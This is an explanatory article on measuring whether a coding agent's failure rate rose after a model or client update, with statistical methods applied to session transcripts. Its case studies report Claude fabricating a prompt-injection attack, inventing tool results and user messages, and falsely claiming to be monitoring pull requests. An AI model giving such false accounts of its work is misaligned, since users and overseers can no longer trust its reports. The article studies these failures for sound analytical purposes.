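# Did the agent get worse at the model update? Comparing failure rates in session transcripts before and after

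## What counts as a regression, and what a version boundary is

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model work on a software project. The model reads files, runs commands and edits code through tools, and the program returns the results to the model until the job is finished or the user steps in. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents. Both companies release new models several times a year and update the surrounding software far more often. Sometimes an agent fails badly soon after an update, for example by deleting work or claiming to have run tests that it never ran. The user then wants to know whether the new version caused the failure, or whether the old version sometimes failed in the same way and the user had been lucky.

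A *regression* is a rise in the failure rate caused by a change to the system. A failure that was just as common before the change is not a regression, even if somebody has only now noticed it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) covers five updates within model families, plus the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. It reports that an update can raise average accuracy while the new model fails on individual items that the old one got right. Higher scores in a release announcement therefore don't rule out a regression that a user complains about. But a single task that worked last week and fails today isn't enough to establish a higher failure rate.

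### What the transcript holds

Memory is a poor guide here, but coding agents keep logs. A *session transcript* is the stored record of one agent session. Claude Code writes it to the user's disk under `~/.claude/projects/`, as a text file with one JSON object (a small structured record) per line. According to Anthropic's *Manage sessions*, a line can hold a message, a tool call or its result, a request to the model, or metadata. *Claude Code Transcript Format* (2026), a short technical note, lists a timestamp and the client version among the common fields, and each model response also includes a model name. Codex keeps its files under `~/.codex/sessions/`, sorted by date. According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Session Forensics* (2026), one type of entry in these files gives the client version and another gives the active model for the coming turn.

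Claude Code deletes session transcripts after 30 days by default. Willison (2025) called this "nasty" and changed the `cleanupPeriodDays` setting to 99,999 days, or about 274 years. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation of an open-source monitoring project, reports that on one machine with a history of roughly 3,000 files, 330 of the 345 sessions in the prompt history had no surviving transcript. The oldest transcripts are deleted first, so a user who starts a before-and-after comparison three weeks after an update may have only about nine days of transcripts from the old version.

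The transcript format also changes between versions, according to Anthropic, which warns that scripts that read the files directly can break on any release. A search pattern may therefore find more failures after an update only because the same records are written differently.

### Incidents divided by exposure

An *incident* is one occurrence of a failure that meets a written definition. "The agent edited a file that the user had told it to leave alone" is probably specific enough, but "the agent ignored me" is not, because its meaning varies with the reader's mood. The log's own fields are less helpful for identifying incidents than they look. Apache SkyWalking found an error flag on only 85.5% of tool results, and warns that a missing flag does not mean success. In the same history, a third of what the user typed was stored in a separate record type for messages sent while the agent was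 still working. A search for complaints in ordinary user messages would miss all of these, which may well include attempts to stop the agent.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities to fail: sessions, turns (a *turn* is one model response, with any tool calls in it), tool calls or edits. Incidents divided by exposure give a rate, and the rate in the period before the suspected change is the *base rate*. With k incidents in n units of exposure, the comparison is

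- before: r₀ = k₀ / n₀
- after: r₁ = k₁ / n₁

and the result is either the difference, r₁ − r₀, or the ratio, r₁ / r₀. Suppose 4 of 400 sessions went wrong before an update and 6 of 200 after it. The rates are 1% and 3%, the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is 3. A user deciding whether to go back to the old version needs the difference, which here means two more ruined sessions in every hundred. Somebody hunting for a cause will care more about the ratio, though it swings wildly when the base rate rests on a handful of incidents, and it has no value at all when the base rate is zero.

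The failure count before an update is often given as zero, because users often report that a failure "never happened before". A failure that occurs in one session in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing in any given 100 sessions (0.995 to the power of 100). Even a failure that occurs in 3% of sessions would be absent from 100 sessions about one time in twenty. A month without the failure is therefore weak evidence that the old version didn't have the fault, unless the month included a very large number of sessions.

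The choice of exposure can determine whether the agent appears to have gotten worse. In this invented example, a user has 12 incidents before an update and 12 after it. After the update, the user works in half as many sessions, each twice as long, and the agent makes twice as many tool calls per turn.

| Exposure | Before | After | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 12 in 200 (6 per 100) | 12 in 100 (12 per 100) | 2 |
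| Turns | 12 in 8,000 (1.5 per 1,000) | 12 in 8,000 (1.5 per 1,000) | 1 |
| Tool calls | 12 in 6,000 (2 per 1,000) | 12 in 12,000 (1 per 1,000) | 0.5 |

The failure rate doubled, stayed level or halved depending on the denominator, and each calculation is correct. Gaps of this size occur in real data. SyFI, which publishes the TraceLab collection of coding-agent sessions, reports 5,319 Claude Code sessions with 305,005 tool calls and 2,739 Codex sessions with 438,814. Claude Code therefore averages about 57 tool calls per session and Codex about 160. If both agents failed once in every hundred sessions, Claude Code's failure rate per tool call would be nearly three times Codex's.

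A sensible default is to match the exposure to the failure, counting destructive commands per shell command, botched edits per edit, and lost afternoons per session. But if the update made the agent take more steps to do the same work, dividing by steps hides part of the damage. Reporting the failure rate under two exposures takes little extra work and shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of exposure.

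Whatever the unit, counting lines in the file is not a substitute for counting the unit itself. In the history that Apache SkyWalking measured, one model response took up 2.09 lines on average, ranging from 1.59 to 2.51 across sessions. Some records appeared twice. Helper agents that the main agent starts (*subagents*) have their own files, and listing the obvious folder found 107 of these files, while a full search found 2,910.

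### "The update" is several updates

A *version boundary* is the moment when one version of a component replaced another for a given user. A coding agent has many components, and they change on different days. Much of what changes is in the *harness*, the software around the model: the system prompt, tools, context management and default settings.

| Layer | What changes it | What a Claude Code transcript records |
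| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A new model release | Model name on each response |
| Model identifier or alias | A new target for the alias, or the user's own choice | Model name on each response |
| Serving infrastructure | The provider's work on routing, classifiers and sampling | No field for it among those that Apache SkyWalking describes |
| Effort (how much the model reasons before it acts) | New defaults or the user's setting | No effort label in Apache SkyWalking's measurements |
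| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Client releases | The full text, in some recent versions |
| Client software | Near-daily releases | Version number, message by message |
| The user's projects and habits | The user | Prompts, working directory, code branch |

**Weights and identifiers.** Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model identifier refers to a *model snapshot*, a fixed set of weights and configuration, and that Anthropic "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". An improved version gets a new identifier. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this also holds for names without a date, such as `claude-opus-4-8`, which many people assume point to the newest model. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so they have to rely on Anthropic's word. But the commitment is specific, and anyone who claims that Anthropic quietly swapped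 the model under an unchanged identifier needs evidence strong enough to contradict it.

The commitment does not cover the aliases for earlier models. `claude-sonnet-4-5`, for example, points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* in September 2025, such aliases usually moved within a week of a new snapshot's release, so a user's version boundary could fall several days after the release date.

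Claude Code adds shorter aliases, and the models they point to also change. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, in June 2026 `opus` meant Opus 4.8 for users of Anthropic's own interface, Opus 4.7 on Claude Platform on AWS, and Opus 4.6 on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Foundry. The default model also depended on the type of account, and Claude Code could switch from Opus to the smaller Sonnet when a user reached a usage threshold. Two colleagues with the same setting can therefore cross the version boundary in different months. For example, the November 9 entry in Anthropic's changelog (2026) says that saved choices of Fable 5.1 moved to the new Fable 5.2 immediately on the Pro and Max plans, but on Team and Enterprise plans only when the organisation allowed it.

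**Serving infrastructure.** Anthropic guarantees only that the weights and configuration stay the same under a fixed model identifier. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next word from the model's probabilities) can still change. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor and occasional, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a previously stable identifier starts to behave differently. The differences are not always minor. Serving faults in August and September 2025 lowered the quality of answers while the model names stayed the same.

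Random variation can look like such a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function that passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day, and takes this as a sign of silent infrastructure changes. That may be right, but a model that samples its words can write different code on two runs even when nothing has changed. A steady failure rate of, say, 30% would often produce one pass followed by one failure.

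The effort setting tends to change along with the model, which makes their effects hard to separate. In June 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed the default as `xhigh` for Opus 4.7 and `high` for Opus 4.8, and Claude Code applied the new model's default on first use even if the user had earlier chosen another level. A user on default settings who moved from 4.7 to 4.8 therefore also went down one named effort level. Keeping the same named level would not fully make the comparison fair, because Anthropic calibrates the scale separately for each model. Anthropic also gave lower default effort as one of the causes in its April 2026 postmortem on Claude Code.

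The transcript may not help much here. Apache SkyWalking lists effort among the labels missing from the transcript, although Anthropic's *claude directory* includes "request parameters" among the things a transcript can hold.

**System prompt and client.** In the same measurements, Claude Code versions 2.1.259 to 2.1.286 stored the system prompt in their session records, but none of the 56,505 records from versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.252 contained it. In those older sessions, a change to the system prompt can be detected only through its effects.

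Client releases are so frequent that almost any date is near one. Anthropic's changelog has seven dated entries between October 30 and November 10, 2026. Some of the changes directly affect what an analyst would count. On November 3, the file-reading tool began returning the full content of an unchanged file on a second reading, instead of a short notice. The same day's entry also lists a change to the effort level of subagents that run on a different model from the main conversation. The client can also behave differently under the same version number, because by default it fetches feature flags (remote switches for parts of its behaviour) from a server.

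Users bring new and often harder work to a new model because they have read that it can handle it. They may also let it run longer unattended. After one bad failure, they watch more closely and catch problems they would have scrolled past before. Applying the same written definition of failure to old and new transcripts corrects for the closer attention, but not for the harder work.

A single session can also span a version boundary, because the client version can change partway through, as Pearce notes in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session*. One transcript that Apache SkyWalking examined contained a pause of 659 hours, about 27 days, during which the client went from version 2.1.220 to 2.1.251. The model may not change with the client, since Anthropic keeps resumed conversations on the model they were using. Sorting individual turns by the model and version recorded in the file is therefore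 safer than sorting whole sessions by date.

### Three claims of rising difficulty

"It got worse with the update" combines three claims: the failure rate rose, it rose at the date of the update, and the change in model version caused the rise.

Showing that the failure rate rose requires counts made under a single definition and a larger gap than chance would readily produce. For example, there might be two incidents before an update and five after it, with equal exposure. If the rate had not changed, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either period, and five or more of the seven would fall in the later one 23% of the time. The count should also exclude the failure that prompted the user to look, since there would have been no investigation without it. That leaves two incidents before and four after. Chance alone would put four or more of the six in the later period 34% of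 the time, so little evidence of a rise remains. *Clustering*, the tendency of failures to occur together in one session, weakens it further, because three incidents in one derailed session are closer to one observation than to three.

A higher average after the boundary does not show that the rate rose at that date. For example, weekly rates might be 2, 2, 4 and 4 incidents per thousand turns before an update, and 4 in each of the four weeks after it. The average rises from 3 to 4, but the update can't explain the increase because the rate jumped two weeks earlier. Catching this requires looking at the rate over time, and preferably estimating a *changepoint*, the date when the rate shifted, from the data instead of taking the date from the release notes.

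*That the model version caused it* is the hardest claim to establish, because even a well-supported date fits every layer that changed on that date. Such an overlapping change is a *confounder*, and some are unavoidable. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.8 requires Claude Code 2.1.154 or later, so a user with an older client had to change both at once. Separating their effects requires finding or creating turns in which the layers did not all change together, such as the old model under the new client, or two models used during the same week at the same effort. Resumed conversations supply some turns with the old model under the new client, but they are a skewed sample because they are older and often longer than the rest. A user can also create the contrast by selecting a full model name instead of an alias, which keeps the weights fixed while the client continues to change.

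## A fabricated security incident two days after an upgrade

Jeff Huber had been building a hobby web and phone app with Claude Opus 4.7 for about ten days when Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on Thursday, May 28, 2026. He switched at once. In the early hours of Saturday, Claude reported a security incident that had never happened, and Huber made a decision based on it. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, which he published as therealjhuber, tells the story with excerpts from the transcript.

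In his setup, Claude Code wrote the changes, Codex reviewed them, and a change merged automatically once it passed review. At 02:32 Pacific time, Codex blocked a documentation change, but it merged anyway because Claude had issued the merge command in the same batch as the command that read the verdict. A later change fixed this error. Five minutes later, Claude added a note to a draft pull request (a proposed code change) description, saying that one of the files it had read contained a prompt-injection attempt, which is planted text that tries to give an agent new instructions. There was no such text. Claude searched for it, found nothing and withdrew the note at 02:39, before publishing it.

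At 02:51 Claude reported the same attack again, this time in a different file, and gave Huber a multiple-choice question about how to proceed. He chose to investigate. Then he asked whether the attack was real, and Claude replied, "I hallucinated it. It is not real." Huber asked for a handoff document for a fresh session and specified that it must contain no hallucinations. In that document Claude made its third fabrication in 24 minutes, writing that a command had returned a long run of consecutive numbers when it had returned an empty list. Claude corrected this at 03:01.

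Huber offers three explanations but notes that he can't see inside the model. The first is that language models fill gaps with plausible stories. His operating manual for the agent was full of warnings about prompt injection, so an injection was the most readily available story. The second is the length of the session. The client had repeatedly compacted it (replaced older conversation with a summary), and every turn brought back the manual and a 127-item task list. The third is that Claude bundled commands to save time and sent even more when one returned nothing.

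None of these explanations depends on a version change. Opus 4.7 had the same manual and might have failed in the same way in an equally long session. They don't rule out a version effect either, since a new model could bundle commands more often or handle a long context less well. Huber mentions the switch for clarity and doesn't blame it.

Huber's impression was that errors became more frequent as the session grew. If so, session length is a confounder, because the turns on the new model may also have come late in a long session. The harness changed as well. According to the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.154, the version that introduced Opus 4.8, Anthropic made a shorter system prompt the default for the new model but not for Opus 4.7 and earlier. A user who moved from 4.7 to 4.8 on that client therefore changed the system prompt along with the model. The same release restricted multiple-choice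 questions to decisions that Claude can't make itself, and the second fabrication reached Huber through a multiple-choice question, though that may well be a coincidence. He kept the effort setting at "High" on both models, which removes one difference, although "High" may not mean the same thing on each.

### What the older transcripts could have shown

The Opus 4.7 sessions were at most about two weeks old, so Claude Code would not yet have deleted them under its 30-day limit. To search them, Huber would have needed a definition of the failure. "Claude reports a prompt injection that appears in no tool result" would be a bad definition, though easy to search for, because he would have fitted it to the details of an incident he had already seen. A search that narrow would probably find nothing in the older sessions even if Opus 4.7 had invented other things every day.

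A better definition is "Claude reports a tool result, file content or user message that the transcript does not contain". It covers all three of Huber's fabrications and would also cover a made-up test result from the week before, but fabrications that fit it are much harder to search for. Searching for phrases such as "I invented" or "I hallucinated" finds only the fabrications that Claude later withdrew. A fabrication that nobody questioned looks like an ordinary progress report, so finding it means comparing Claude's statements with the recorded tool results, if only for a random sample of turns. The comparison has to use the records themselves. Huber had Claude extract the quotations for his article from its own transcript, which is fine for telling the story but not for counting how often Claude's reports are false.

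A single confirmed fabrication under Opus 4.7 would have shown him that the failure did not begin with the new version, but finding none would have been much weaker evidence that it did.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a failure occurs in a fraction p of sessions, and that sessions are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no failure in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so it is possible to ask how high p can be before a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time:

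- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

By the *rule of three*, if n sessions contain no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with that record, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be far lower or even zero.

In an invented example, a user finds no fabrications in 400 sessions before an update and one in the 40 sessions after it. The 400 clean sessions put an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the earlier fabrication rate. If the true rate were 0.75% throughout, the 40 later sessions would contain at least one fabrication with probability 1 − 0.9925⁴⁰, or 26%. So the user's experience is compatible with an update that changed nothing. The next table repeats the calculation for clean records of other lengths.

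| Clean sessions before the update | Upper bound on the rate | Chance of at least one incident in the next 40 sessions, at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6% | 92% |
| 100 | 3% | 70% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4% |

It takes about 2,300 clean sessions to bring the last column down to 5%. Few individual users have that many, and Huber certainly didn't in ten days of very long sessions. He gives no session count, but if it was 20, a perfect record under Opus 4.7 would have been consistent with a fabrication rate as high as about one session in seven.

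### An exact test for rare incidents

The 26% assumes the highest incident rate consistent with the clean record. *Fisher's exact test* doesn't require choosing a rate. It takes the total number of sessions with an incident as given and calculates how likely those sessions would be to come after the update if the update had made no difference. It works with very small counts, for which the usual approximations are unreliable.

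The invented example has 440 sessions, 40 of them after the update. If the update changed nothing, the one bad session is equally likely to be any of the 440, so the probability that it falls among the last 40 is 40/440, or about 0.09. This is the one-sided p-value, the chance of a split at least this unfavourable to the new version when there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so a single incident is not significant here, even after 400 clean sessions.

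Three incidents in three separate sessions, all after the update, are strong evidence that something changed around that date. If nothing had changed, the first bad session would fall among the last 40 with probability 40/440, the second with probability 39/439 and the third with probability 38/438. The probability of all three is about 0.0007.

Huber also had three fabrications, but they all occurred in one session. The second repeated the first, and all three came out of the same overloaded context. The test assumes independent incidents, so this cluster counts as one, and with the invented session numbers the p-value is 0.09 and not 0.0007. (A larger log allows a finer correction for clustering than simply counting bad sessions.)

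Searching old transcripts can also change the test's result. If the user finds one missed fabrication from before the update, there is one bad session before and one after, and the p-value rises from 0.09 to 0.17. With three bad sessions after the update, one earlier fabrication raises the p-value only from 0.0007 to about 0.003. The user can then still conclude that the failure rate rose, but can no longer say that the agent never fabricated anything before the update.

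For a single incident, the p-value is the share of the exposure that came after the update, so it depends on whether exposure is measured in sessions or turns. If the 40 later sessions were long and contained 30% of all turns, the p-value would be 0.30 by turns instead of 0.09 by sessions. Turns are probably the fairer unit for a failure that seems to become more likely as a session grows, but counting turns still ignores the difference between turn 50 and turn 2,000. Comparing turns at similar depths in their sessions would be better still.

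### The incident that started the search

Even 0.09 overstates the evidence that the update caused the incident. The calculation assumes that the incident could have occurred in any of the 440 sessions and that the user would have run the same test in every case. But Huber wrote his account because of what happened on Saturday morning. If the same thing had happened a week earlier, under Opus 4.7, he might have written much the same article without a new model in it. Most comparisons made after an update come from users who have just had a bad failure, so those comparisons are guaranteed to include an incident after the update.

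Frequent updates make this worse. In the week of Huber's switch, according to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code went from version 2.1.150 to 2.1.157.

To correct for this, the user leaves the triggering incident out of the count and uses it only to form the hypothesis and define the failure. The user writes down that definition, then starts a fresh count with the next session. The user also excludes the sessions between the update and the incident, because sessions before the first failure are clean by definition.

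Counting failures in new sessions can settle the question fairly quickly if the failure has become common. Suppose the new version fabricates something in one session in 40. Another 40 sessions would have a 64% chance of containing at least one more case. If 120 new sessions contain none, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate at 2.5%, and a rate of one in 40 becomes hard to defend. Almost no single user runs enough sessions to measure the rate of a failure that occurs once in 1,000.

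The comparison is still biased, because a user who starts investigating at the first fabrication he notices has noticed none before it. His past looks clean partly because an earlier discovery would have made him start sooner. Rereading the old transcripts can turn up cases he missed, but comparing a past selected this way with a fresh count still tends to make the new version look worse. Using both models in the same weeks avoids this problem. The user can toss a coin to choose which half of the new sessions will use `claude-opus-4-7`, selected by its full name, and apply the same definition to both halves. Because the two models get different system prompts, this compares each model together with its prompt, which is still the comparison a user needs when deciding whether to switch back.

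### Reports from other users

Huber was not the only one to see something like this. Users report faults in Claude Code on a public issue tracker on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The Japanese article *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, which examines whether Opus 4.8 had become weaker after its release, collects dozens of these reports. Eight of them, from May 30 to June 18, 2026, resemble Huber's case:

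- Three describe invented tool results. In one, Claude stated specific search results before the search had returned, and they didn't match what came back.
- Four describe invented user messages. On June 18, for example, a user asked why Claude had done an analysis that nobody had requested. Claude justified it by quoting a message in Japanese that the user had never written, and conceded this only after seeing the client's own record of the conversation.
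- One is close to Huber's phantom attack: Claude took clean input for corrupted or injected tool output.

These reports establish that the failure is real and that several people have run into it. But they don't show how often it happens, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions Opus 4.8 ran in those three weeks, and users don't file an issue when a session goes well. If, hypothetically, Claude invented a user message in one session in 100,000 and people ran a million sessions a day, there would be 200 cases in 20 days. Eight reports would then be 4% of the cases, and most users would still never encounter the failure.

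A growing number of reports isn't evidence of a growing failure rate either if usage is growing too. Opus 4.8 became the default model on several Claude Code plans at its release. On June 12 Anthropic withdrew two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users who tried to select Fable got an error message directing them to Opus 4.8. Six of the eight reports date from about June 11 or later. More people using the model at a constant failure rate would produce roughly this pattern. The article also concentrates on the period after June 12, because its subject is a suspected decline after that date, so it would tend to include more reports from that period.

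Opus 4.8 was not the first model to invent user messages. By April 2026, before its release, Young had described in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* how Claude Code, while monitoring training runs in a loop, sent itself messages that began with "Human:" and then acted on them. One reply in the thread asked whether this was new in Opus 4.7, and another described the same problem on Opus 4.6 at the end of March. These older cases don't show that the rate stayed level between versions.

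Reports are more useful as a source of mechanisms. yurukusa (2026) proposes one in *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?*, an independent page whose author maintains free safety add-ons for Claude Code and also sells a handbook on false claims of success. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once. When one fails, the client may cancel the others, whose results then come back empty or as a cancellation notice. The model sometimes fills the gap with the output it would have expected. This fits Huber's night fairly well, since commands were bundled and some returned nothing. It can also be checked, because a cancelled batch shortly before a fabrication should be visible in the transcript. If the proposal is right, a change in how the client cancels tool calls could raise or lower the fabrication rate with no change to the model.

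In line with yurukusa's account, some users said on GitHub that the fabrications stopped, or became far rarer, when they went back to Opus 4.7. This is weak evidence because the failure is rare. If the rate were 0.75% per session on either model, a user who had just seen a fabrication would still have a 74% chance of seeing none in the next 40 sessions.

### Better honesty scores for the same model

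Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on the day Opus 4.8 came out, reports test results that seem to contradict this. It describes honesty in agentic settings as markedly improved. In one test, the model had to summarize the transcript of a coding session that had partly failed. Opus 4.8 left out important failures 3.7% of the time, against 27.6% for Mythos Preview, a more capable model. (The card calls this a five-fold drop, but the two figures give a factor of about 7.5.) The improvement over Opus 4.7 was almost as large. In another test, the model had to trace a value through deliberately misleading code. Opus 4.7 answered incorrectly 25% of the time, and Opus 4.8 never did.

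Two further tests come closer to Huber's problem. In the first, models received 500 prompts to run code or read a file without a tool for doing so, and any made-up output counted as a hallucination. Opus 4.8 did best of the models tested. Anthropic had built this set from prompts on which Opus 4.6 hallucinated, and warns that Opus 4.6 therefore looks worse on it than it should. A triggering incident creates the same selection effect. In the second test, the prompts referred to something that wasn't there, such as a missing attachment. Opus 4.8 scored slightly below Opus 4.7 on this test, with overlapping margins of error.

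Unlike the GitHub reports, these results come from a known number of trials, and Anthropic ran the same tests on the old and new models. They count against the claim that Opus 4.8 is less honest in general, but they are much less informative about a session like Huber's. The summary test measures whether the model omits real failures, whereas Huber's agent described an attack that never happened. The summary and code-tracing tests are also short "toy" evaluations, which Anthropic says are less predictive for long contexts, where it considers such failures most likely. Most of the alignment testing also covers the model rather than Claude Code as a product, so it could easily miss a fault caused by cancelled tool calls or a new system prompt.

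The system card reports fabrications from ordinary work. Anthropic's researchers flagged shortcomings by hand in a sample of about 5,600 internal sessions with the final Opus 4.8. In one of the five published examples, Claude kept telling a user that it was monitoring a set of pull requests when no monitoring process was running, even after several corrections and after writing itself a note about the problem. When the user asked at turn 2,739 whether it was actually monitoring them, Claude said no. Anthropic chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. As far as a sample of this size can show, Anthropic says, the failures were relatively similar in type and magnitude to those of earlier models. The change it saw in daily use was therefore smaller than the change in its test scores.

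Even if the improvement in the tests carried over fully to real work, stories like Huber's would still appear. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an update cuts the fabrication rate from one session in 200 to one in 1,000, and that 10,000 users each run 400 sessions before the update and 40 after it. About 13% of users see no fabrication in their first 400 sessions, and about 4% see at least one in the next 40. About 53 users are in both groups. They can truthfully report that the agent made nothing up in 400 sessions before the update and then did within 40 sessions after it, even though the update made fabrications one-fifth as common.

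## Malformed tool calls counted by model in one user's logs

Malformed tool calls are easier to count than fabrications because Claude Code can't run them and reports an error. On June 2, 2026, five days after the release of Opus 4.8, a user filed issue #64774 on Claude Code's GitHub tracker with a count of these errors from local session logs. Opus 4.8 had produced 148 in about 9,805 turns, while Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had produced none.

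*Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* gives these figures in a secondary account of the issue and treats them as stronger evidence than an impression. The account leaves out how many turns the user ran on the older models, when those turns took place, which client versions the user ran and whether Anthropic replied. The two zeros are hard to interpret without the number of turns on the older models.

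### What the client counts as a failure

A model can't run a command itself. In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher explains how a tool call works. The model receives the conversation and a list of tools as one long text. To call a tool, it writes special markers around the tool's name and arguments, with the more complex arguments probably written as JSON. The surrounding software recognises this pattern, checks the arguments against the tool's schema (a description of the fields it accepts) and runs the tool. Anthropic also offers a *strict mode*, which appears to stop the model from producing anything that doesn't fit the schema. According to Ronacher, Claude Code doesn't use it, presumably because Anthropic limits how complex tool definitions can be in that mode. The model therefore follows the format mainly because it learned to in training.

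A tool call can be malformed in several places. Some users of Opus 4.8 saw a stray word such as "court" or "count" where the opening marker belonged, and the call then appeared as text and never ran. The Prompt Shelf, an anonymous site, shows a file-reading call that breaks off before its closing brace. When Claude Code detects a malformed call, it reports that the tool call could not be parsed. Two people who search the same transcripts for that error should get the same number, but they may get different numbers if they have to recognise failures from the wording of a conversation.

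The 148 errors are probably a minimum for the malformed calls in those turns. Ronacher looked through Claude Code's compressed code and found that the client repairs a good deal of malformed input, mostly without notifying the user. It accepts alternative names for some fields, drops unknown fields and fixes broken character codes. Other failures may leave no error. In issue #68510, a user of Opus 4.8 reported turns that ended after 15 to 30 seconds with no output.

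Anthropic also changes what the client repairs. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude Code began repairing malformed inputs to TaskCreate, one of its tools, on June 8. A user who compared May with late June could find fewer errors even if the model made just as many mistakes. Counting every kind of tool error would be even less reliable, because in May the client stopped reporting some searches that found no match as failed commands.

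Turns are a reasonable denominator here, but attempted tool calls would be better, because some turns contain no tool call and can't fail in this way. The count of attempts must include the failed ones, which a count of properly recorded tool calls would leave out. If, for example, Opus 4.8 had tried to use a tool in 7,000 of the 9,805 turns, its failure rate would be 2.1% per attempt.

### The interval for a proportion

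With turns as the exposure, the rate is 148/9,805, or 1.51%. That is one failure in about 66 turns. A different week of the same work would have given a somewhat different figure, and a *confidence interval* shows how much of that variation to expect from chance. For a proportion p measured in n independent turns, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

- standard error: √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0151 × 0.9849/9,805) ≈ 0.12 percentage points
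- interval: 1.51% ± 0.24 points, or about 1.27% to 1.75%

This formula doesn't work for the older models. They had no failures, so p and the width of the interval are both zero, which would mean the true rate is exactly zero. The rule of three gives a sensible upper bound instead, but calculating it requires the number of turns.

The interval for Opus 4.8 is also too narrow. The formula treats the 9,805 turns as independent trials, but turns in the same session share a conversation, a project and a set of tools. If one of these causes malformed calls, it does so repeatedly.

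### The design effect

The *design effect* measures how much this dependence inflates the variance. Suppose that a session has m turns, and that each turn scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the turns are independent, the variance of the session's total is m times the variance of one turn. If any two turns in the session have a correlation of ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρ times that variance. Dividing the larger variance by the smaller gives

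design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

When ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and the simple interval is correct. When ρ is 1, every turn in a session has the same outcome, so a session of 100 turns counts as only one observation. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

The account doesn't include the session lengths or how the failures were spread across sessions, so 100 turns per session and ρ = 0.1 are assumptions. With these values, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Its square root is 3.3, so the margin grows from 0.24 to 0.80 points and the interval becomes about 0.7% to 2.3%. The next table keeps 100 turns per session and varies ρ.

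| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent turns | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 9,805 | 1.27% to 1.75% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 4,927 | 1.17% to 1.85% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 1,648 | 0.92% to 2.10% |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 900 | 0.71% to 2.31% |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 319 | 0.17% to 2.85% |

For a rare failure, a correlation of 0.1 means strong clustering. In a standard model of such data (the beta-binomial), about 71% of the 100-turn sessions would contain no failure, compared with 22% if the turns were independent. Unequal session lengths raise the design effect further, because long sessions contribute most of the turns. If half the sessions have 20 turns and half have 180, the average is 100, but the right value of m is 164 (the average weighted by session length), and the design effect rises to 17.3.

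Clustering also makes a clean record on Opus 4.7 weaker evidence of a low failure rate. If the turns were independent and the true rate were 1.51%, 200 turns without a failure would occur only about 5% of the time. With the clustering assumed above, it would take about nine clean sessions of 100 turns, or 900 turns, to be equally surprising. This user ran 9,805 turns on Opus 4.8 within days of its release, so they may well have run 900 on Opus 4.7 in the weeks before. Not knowing the number of Opus 4.7 turns is a real gap, but it probably doesn't overturn the finding that this user's parse failures became more frequent with Opus 4.8.

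An analyst who has the transcripts can use a *cluster bootstrap* instead of guessing ρ. The analyst draws whole sessions at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then calculates the failure rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates form an interval that accounts for the clustering. This method works poorly when there are only a handful of sessions, but so do the alternatives.

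### One failure and its retries

Retries make failures especially dependent on one another. In issue #68352, filed on June 14, a user of Opus 4.8 reported nine malformed tool calls in one session and 128 malformed retries in another. One session like the second could account for 128 of the 148 failures in #64774, which would leave a failure rate of about 0.2% in the remaining turns. Nothing suggests that the data included such a session, but it can't be ruled out from the total alone. The number of sessions with at least one failure would be more informative than the total.

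A user who ran into such a loop recorded the raw data from Anthropic's server. ACE Blog's *Fixing "The model's tool call could not be parsed" in Claude Code* describes a response from Opus 4.8 that ended with the signal for a tool call but contained only a block of reasoning. The author concludes that the model ran out of output tokens (pieces of words), because reasoning used 3,120 of the response's 3,165 tokens and the author considers the other 45 too few for a complete tool call. This explanation is doubtful because 3,165 is the number of tokens the model produced, not its limit, and Anthropic's interface has a different signal for a response that hits its limit. The 45 tokens could just as well have been a short tool call that the server discarded because it was malformed.

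The observation about retries is more useful than the explanation. The automatic retry started from the same conversation and failed in the same way. The Prompt Shelf describes a similar loop, in which Claude kept attempting the broken call even after the user told it to answer without tools.

One way to handle these chains is to count only the first failure and ignore the retries until a tool call succeeds. Chain length is worth measuring separately because the client can change it without any change to the model. Suppose ten chains start in every 1,000 fresh attempts, both before and after an update, and no retry succeeds. If the old client retries once and the new one five times, the logged failures rise from 20 to 60. The user loses more time after the update, but the model is no more likely to produce a malformed call on a fresh attempt.

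### Old model last month, or both models this month

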